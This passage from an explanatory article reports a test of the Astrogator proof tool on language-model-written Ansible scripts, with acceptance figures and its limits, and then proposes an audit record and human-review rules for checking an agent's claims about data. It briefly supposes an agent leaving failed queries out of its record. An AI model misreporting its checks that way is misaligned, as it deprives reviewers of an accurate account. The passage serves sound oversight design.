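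The researchers had six language models write 1,260 scripts for 21 tasks. Running the scripts on test machines showed that 334 were correct.

| | Astrogator accepted it | Astrogator rejected it |
|---|---|---|
| Correct script | 277 | 57 |
| Incorrect script | 70 | 856 |

Astrogator rejected 17% of the correct scripts and accepted 7.6% of the incorrect ones. Of the scripts it accepted, 79.8% were correct, compared with 26.5% of all scripts.

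Astrogator's proofs let through 70 bad scripts, or one in 13. Of these, 61 would have worked under some extra assumption, for example that a certain user account existed. On one task, 49 of 60 scripts copied a file from the wrong computer, which would be fine if the two computers held identical files. Astrogator lists such assumptions so that a user can reject them, but in the test no user reviewed them before the scripts were accepted. The researchers also wrote the formal statements themselves, so the test doesn't show whether ordinary users would notice a wrong one.

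Astrogator covers Ansible scripts and can't check a data analysis. A similar tool for claims would need a formal language for describing quantities such as "minutes asleep, excluding naps, on each of these 14 nights", and a reliable list of what each column holds. It still wouldn't test whether the data are accurate.

### What to record and what to send to a person

Anyone who doubts a verdict later should be able to repeat the check and see each choice behind it. For the step claim, the record could look like this:

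| Part of the record | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim, as the claimant wrote it | "You took more than 8,000 steps on five of the last seven days" |
| Specification | Days from 23 to 29 November 2026 with a step count above 8,000; all seven days need a record |
| Data version | Copy of the daily table from 30 November, with its fingerprint |
| Checker | Model, version and instructions |
| All queries, in order | Recorded days: 7. Days above 8,000 steps: 4 |
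| Result | 4 |
| Rule | The result must equal the claimed number exactly |
| Verdict | Contradicted |
| Review | Who looked at it, what they read and whether they changed the verdict |

The specification and the rule need a time stamp from before the first query, and software should log the queries so that the agent can't leave out failed ones. When a reviewer overturns a verdict, the claim can go into the next test set as a natural error.

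Some claims should always go to a person who knows the data:

- claims where a wrong verdict could seriously hurt someone, such as one about a drug dose or an accusation of fraud
- claims on which two reasonable readings, or two separately written programs, give different verdicts
- claims whose verdict would change if one record were wrong or missing
- claims about causes, about quality, or about whether an analysis was appropriate
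- claims for which no query would run
- kinds of claim that the test set doesn't cover

A random sample of all the other claims should go to a person too, including those that passed, because missed errors raise no flag.
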